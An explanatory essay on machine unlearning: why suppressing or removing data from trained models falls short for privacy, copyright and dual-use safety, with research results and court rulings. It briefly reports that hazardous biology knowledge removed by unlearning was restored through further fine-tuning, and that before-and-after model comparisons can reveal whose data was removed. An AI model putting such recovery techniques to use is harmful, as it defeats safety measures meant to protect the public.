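If a developer trains a model to withhold Susan's number, the number may still be in the parameters. Information that a model seems to have forgotten can sometimes return, as Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) and other studies have found. If Susan does not want her data in the model at all, suppressing it does not meet her objection.

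Removal has the opposite gap. Even if the developer retrains the model without any document known to contain the number, the model could still generate it. This is unlikely to happen by chance, since there are ten billion possible ten-digit sequences. More likely, the developer missed a copy or a user types the number into the prompt.

Even when removal works perfectly, it may do little to keep health information private. If a patient withdraws her records and the developer retrains the model without them, the model may still infer her illness from a few facts about her, because it has learned from thousands of similar patients how age, symptoms and medicines go together. None of her records is left to delete, and the other patients may all have agreed to the use of theirs.

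Some harm also comes from outputs that are harmless in themselves. An explanation of an ordinary chemical reaction could help a student with an exam or give a would-be poisoner the one missing detail. The text is the same in both cases, so no change to the model can allow one use and prevent the other.

Finally, unlearning can damage abilities unrelated to the target. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* ("Once the Chat History Is Deleted, Has the Model Really Forgotten?"), reports a case from Hefei University of Technology, where researchers applied an existing unlearning method to a model that handles both images and text. When they asked which city a person lived in, the model repeated a single word over and over. It gave the same word when they asked about the colour of the person's hair in a photograph. The model would have scored well on a test that counted only leaked facts.

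These objections vary in strength. The misuse objection applies equally to a chemistry textbook, so it is hardly specific to unlearning. Better methods could reduce the damage to other abilities. The inference problem looks permanent, because a model that couldn't generalise from other patients would be of little medical use.

### Where Spiderman begins and ends

Every removal method needs a list of what to remove. For a phone number, that list is at least easy to describe. It is harder to describe for a character such as Spiderman. If a developer deleted every official picture of him from an image generator's training data, the model would still learn his appearance from fan art and photographs of children in costume. If the developer deleted those too, captions and plot summaries would still describe him. Deleting more would start to affect other superheroes in similar colours, and nothing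 in the data shows where the developer should stop.

In Triantafillou and colleagues' formal account, a model has unlearned a concept when it matches a model retrained without *any* example of that concept. But a developer usually has only some of the examples, and those examples don't determine which concept to remove. Ten pictures of Spiderman, for instance, are also pictures of superheroes and of people in masks. Text requests can be ambiguous too. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, "forget Stephen King" might refer to his life, his novels or any discussion of the films based on them.

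Models can also learn from small traces of data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Deleting every document written in French would not have prevented this.

### Keeping knowledge out from the start

The strongest recent results come from leaving material out before training begins. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total, while a milder one used a separate model to review some of the flagged text and keep what looked harmless.

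When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance on the hazardous topics. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge as models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use the relevant facts when the prompt contained them. Cooper and colleagues had described this limit, noting that removing data does not control what information users supply.

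Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model did so poorly on medical text that an ordinary model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

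The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. The trend has not yet been shown to continue up to the largest commercial models or to hold for real hazards.

Another approach tolerates mistakes in the filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers unwanted knowledge into designated parameters so that a developer can remove it. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused. It also removed biology better than filtering did when some labels were wrong, partly because unlabelled biology text still mostly changed the designated parameters.

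Tests of unlearning have also improved. The Hefei team built a benchmark around 1,000 invented people with computer-generated faces. It separately scores how well a model forgets, keeps the facts it should retain, and understands images. It also checks whether the answers make sense, which would have caught the model that repeated one word. The team's own method did comparatively well on two widely used models. However, it teaches the model to say "I don't know", and the team's leader, Shi Zenglin, told 王 that such an answer may show only that the model has learned to refuse. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model can still work out forgotten facts through several steps of reasoning, the kind of deduction that places Carlos in Philadelphia.

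### Does the forecast hold?

In their revised paper, Cooper and colleagues call it "unlikely that technical solutions for unlearning will improve significantly anytime soon". That forecast was already debatable when they made it, because *Deep Ignorance* had come out two months earlier.

It still looks about right for changing a finished model. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes current methods as immature, with trade-offs between practicality, completeness and robustness. The filtering results don't contradict this, because filtering means retraining from scratch with a better way of choosing what to leave out.

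The experiments weaken a broader claim in the 2024 version, that there is no clear way to remove a general concept such as how to make a toxic molecule. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately defined dangerous biology too broadly instead of finding its exact boundary, and any loss in performance on other subjects was too small to notice. A rough boundary may be good enough for a topic that makes up a small share of the data.

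None of this helps Susan much, whose number is already in an existing model. No developer will retrain a large model for one phone number, so she would have to wait for the next model and hope that the filter finds every copy.

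## Whether unlearning can satisfy copyright, privacy and safety rules

Whether Susan has to wait for the next model depends on the law as well as the technology. Only removal could satisfy rules about the data a developer trained on, but suppression may be enough for rules about what a system shows its users. Cooper and colleagues examine US copyright, privacy and safety, and conclude that unlearning alone is insufficient in all three areas.

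### Copyright and the trouble with similarity

US copyright protects an author's expression, but not the underlying facts or ideas. A later work infringes if it copies the original and is "substantially similar" to its protected expression. Courts have no formula for judging that similarity. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), a photographer had photographed the basketball player Michael Jordan in mid-leap, and Nike commissioned its own photograph of him in much the same pose. The appeals court found no infringement, because anyone may use the idea of the pose and the two pictures differed in their details. Software can measure how similar two images are, but it can't determine which similarities involve protected expression.

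Even a close copy may be lawful under fair use. Courts look at the facts of each case, including whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. A drawing of Spider-Man might be fair use in a parody but not on a lunchbox, and an image generator has no information about how the drawing will be used.

A developer could add a filter to keep Spiderman out of the outputs. But the filter has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information about Spiderman even if the model has none. The filter would also block lawful parodies.

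Leaving protected pictures out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce similar ones, either. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on set terms. The data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included personal photographs from places such as Disney World. The model still produced a recognisable Mickey when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". Cooper and colleagues think the result could count as substantially similar to Disney's character, though this is their own judgement rather than a court's.

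The same problem undermines a tempting defence against copyright claims. Suppose an illustrator sues an AI company over an output that resembles her drawing. Independently creating something similar is not infringement, so the company retrains its model without the drawing and enters the same prompt. If the model produces much the same picture, the company argues that her drawing can't have been the cause.

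Cooper and colleagues reject this argument because the company can't be sure that the second model was trained without the illustrator's work. The data may still contain copies of her drawing, or other people's pictures based on it. A changed picture wouldn't prove that her drawing mattered either, because two models trained on identical data can also produce different pictures. Retraining many times would help separate her drawing's effect from chance, but it would be enormously expensive and wouldn't deal with the copies that the company had missed.

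### Does a model contain copies?

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* sets aside the question of whether a model's parameters can be a copy of a work. If they can, a filter can't fully solve the copyright problem, because the copy remains in the model.

In November 2025, a Munich court decided that a language model can contain song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced their lyrics, sometimes exactly, in response to simple prompts such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos". The court took this as sufficient proof that the model contained the lyrics, even without knowing what was in the training data (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). According to the law firm CMS, the judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values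 spread across many parameters.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its model or its outputs, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also had to pay damages and disclose its revenue from the lyrics. According to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, the order bars the company from storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. The judgment was not yet final when Meese wrote, and an appeal was likely.

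A filter would satisfy only the part of the order about outputs. But the court's reasoning may also give developers a way to avoid liability. GEMA proved that the model contained the lyrics by getting it to reproduce them. If a developer trained its model to stop reproducing lyrics, a later claimant might struggle to prove that the model contained them, even if they were still recoverable with more effort.

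England's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion a week earlier, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. It held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy because the model did not store the pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

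The EU's Court of Justice had a chance to settle the matter EU-wide in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot, and the Munich judges expected it to. However, in a non-binding opinion in November 2026, the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. One reason, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), is that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. In the full text, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he does discuss training in case the court disagrees, and says that it involves acts of reproduction.

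Szpunar also advised that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves news articles from the web and reuses them in its answers. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, this signals that developers should stop their systems from reproducing articles. Unlearning would not prevent this kind of reuse, because the chatbot fetches the article when the user asks, whether or not it learned the article in training.

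Cooper and colleagues noted that US courts had accepted intermediate copies as fair use in the most similar earlier cases. But in September 2026 the first appeals court to rule on AI training rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from its competitor Westlaw. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, emphasises that Ross meant its tool to compete with Westlaw. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*), so it is unclear how far the ruling extends. Where training itself infringes, suppressing outputs does not address the violation, and even removal comes after the copying has taken place.

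### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data, for example if they withdraw consent or the organisation had no lawful basis for using it. There are exceptions, including some for research and legal obligations. The organisation has to act without undue delay and normally has a month to tell the person what it has done, or up to three months if the request is complex. California gives businesses 45 days, which they can extend once to 90. (Cooper and colleagues call these business days, but the state's regulations count calendar days.)

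A developer could delete the known copies of Susan's number from its training files in that time. Lawyers disagree about whether she can also demand that the developer remove it from the trained model, though unlearning researchers often assume she can. Cooper and colleagues consider the question open, and say requiring a developer to delete a whole model over one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law.

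Regulators have also taken different positions. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store no personal data, which would limit people's rights to a system's inputs and outputs. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said instead that regulators must assess case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that it is only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The board also said regulators could order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model where that was proportionate. Its opinion doesn't settle how completely a model has to forget someone, and Hutson, Whitney and Conrad found no definitive guidance on the point in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article that builds on the unlearning paper.

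The right remedy depends on Susan's complaint. If she objects that nobody asked for her consent, the remedy is to remove her data, and it may not matter what the model can still infer from other people's data. But the developer first has to find her data, and training sets are rarely organised by person. If the data includes photographs, the developer would also have to decide whether to delete only portraits of her, or also family pictures and street scenes in which she appears in the background.

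In July 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum brought technical experts and data protection regulators together. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that most developers were using filters at the time, and that developers were not routinely removing data from models. One proposal was to collect deletion requests and handle them all at the next scheduled retraining. An expert replied that companies may increasingly update an existing base model instead of training a new one from scratch. In that case, a person who requested deletion could wait a very long time.

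Removing data from a model can expose the person who requested the removal. Someone with access to the model before and after can compare its answers and infer whose data was removed. In a 2021 study that Hutson and colleagues describe, this comparison sometimes identified people in the original training data more reliably than an attack on the original model alone.

If Susan mainly wants to stop strangers from getting her number, suppression fits better, and a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice offers it some support. The court held that when Google has to hide search results about a person, it need only do so on the European versions of its search engine. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. Cooper and colleagues see suppressing a model's outputs as the closest match to this approach. The comparison is limited because the ruling was mainly about geography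 and concerned links to pages that other people had published, whereas an AI developer has copied Susan's number into its own training data.

A filter may also need to store the number it is meant to hide. Facebook had a similar problem when it asked users to upload intimate images so that it could recognise them and stop people from sharing them without consent. A developer could store a scrambled version of Susan's number instead, but if the scrambling is simple, a computer could recover the number in minutes by trying all ten billion possibilities. The filter would also miss the number if it were written out in words.

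Hutson and colleagues conclude that filters and refusal training reduce the risk of exposure but can't satisfy a legal duty to erase. This standard is stricter than the one in the unlearning paper, which predicts that regulators will consider whether a developer's efforts were reasonable and how hard it is to extract the information afterwards.

### Orders to delete whole models

US regulators have sometimes avoided the problem by ordering companies to destroy their models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum, a photo app, had unlawfully kept users' pictures, and ordered it to delete any face-recognition models built with them. A 2022 settlement required Kurbo, a weight-management service, to destroy models derived from children's personal information and to report regularly on its compliance.

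Deleting a model is certain to remove what it learned from unlawful data, whereas unlearning is not. Deletion also stops the company from profiting from that learning, which deleting only the original files would not do. But it is a much harsher remedy for a general-purpose model, where the unlawful data may be a tiny part of the training data. Hutson and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who wants courts to consider how much the company was to blame, how much the data contributed to the model and whether a milder remedy would do.

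An order to delete a model also has to cover any smaller models the company has trained with it and any products the company has built it into, because deleting the original leaves those untouched.

### Dual use

Safety policy is less settled than copyright or privacy law. Much of it concerns dual-use models, which people can use for good or harm. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, singled out models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An international scientific report published for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul suggested that unlearning could help remove such abilities.

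Some material, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, is dangerous enough in itself to leave out. More often the danger comes from combining harmless facts. High-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. If a developer deleted all of that chemistry, the model would be no use to a pupil revising for an exam or a nurse asking which cleaning products are unsafe to mix.

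Suppression has different weaknesses. In one study that Cooper and colleagues cite, a model had undergone unlearning for hazardous biology, and researchers restored the ability by training the model further on unrelated, harmless information. The outcome also depends on what people do with a model's answers. The whole purpose of a system that proposes new drug molecules is to lower the expertise required, and finding out whether a molecule is safe takes laboratory work and human trials.

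These are good reasons not to expect a guarantee, but safety policy can work without one. A method that makes weapons harder to build is worth having even if it sometimes fails, but a method that works for most people doesn't help Susan if it fails for her. The chemistry example is also an extreme case, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material on biological threats without noticeably harming performance on other subjects.

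### Best efforts, and who benefits

Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to test each unlearning method against a specific rule. A test for copied text should look for copied passages, and a test for privacy should also catch facts the model has reworded. They also want policymakers to treat unlearning as one of several tools, alongside usage policies, licences and filters. They argue that nobody should expect a model that can do "everything but X", because the flexibility that makes a model useful also makes it hard to restrict.

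Their most contentious recommendation is to judge developers by whether they made reasonable best efforts. If a company had removed the specified data and taken steps to suppress related outputs, regulators would not seek massive fines just because the model still produced something close to that data.

A best-efforts standard could seriously weaken people's rights. Developers chose to collect data on a huge scale without recording whose it was, and this standard lets them use the resulting difficulty of removing it as an excuse. A company that never invested in removal could truthfully say that removal was infeasible. Hutson and colleagues also warn that firms might treat unlearning as a formality and take less care over what they collect.

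The authors' employers add to the concern. Some authors were at Google or Microsoft, and by the time of the revision, two of the paper's eight joint first authors had moved to OpenAI and another to Anthropic. But the authors also include several law professors and a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, so the paper was not simply an industry project.

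The strongest defense of a best-efforts rule is that a standard nobody can meet doesn't protect anyone, because regulators would have to ignore most violations or order the destruction of models over small ones. A best-efforts rule can still be demanding if it carries a penalty. Hutson and colleagues suggest orders requiring a company to remove a person's data where feasible and to delete the model where it is not. Under such an order, a company that neglected to develop removal methods would risk losing its model. They also want independent checks on whether the removal worked, and penalties for the original unlawful collection could still apply.

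That reply is convincing only if someone other than the developer decides what is feasible, and the unlearning paper leaves this to judges and policymakers. Such a standard also needs a measure and someone able to challenge the result, as in legal discovery. In 2011, Judge Peck asked for "reasonably high" recall from document-review software, not perfection. Recall can be estimated by sampling, and the other side in a lawsuit has lawyers and a reason to challenge the estimate. Susan has no access to the model, and there is no agreed measure of forgetting she could use.
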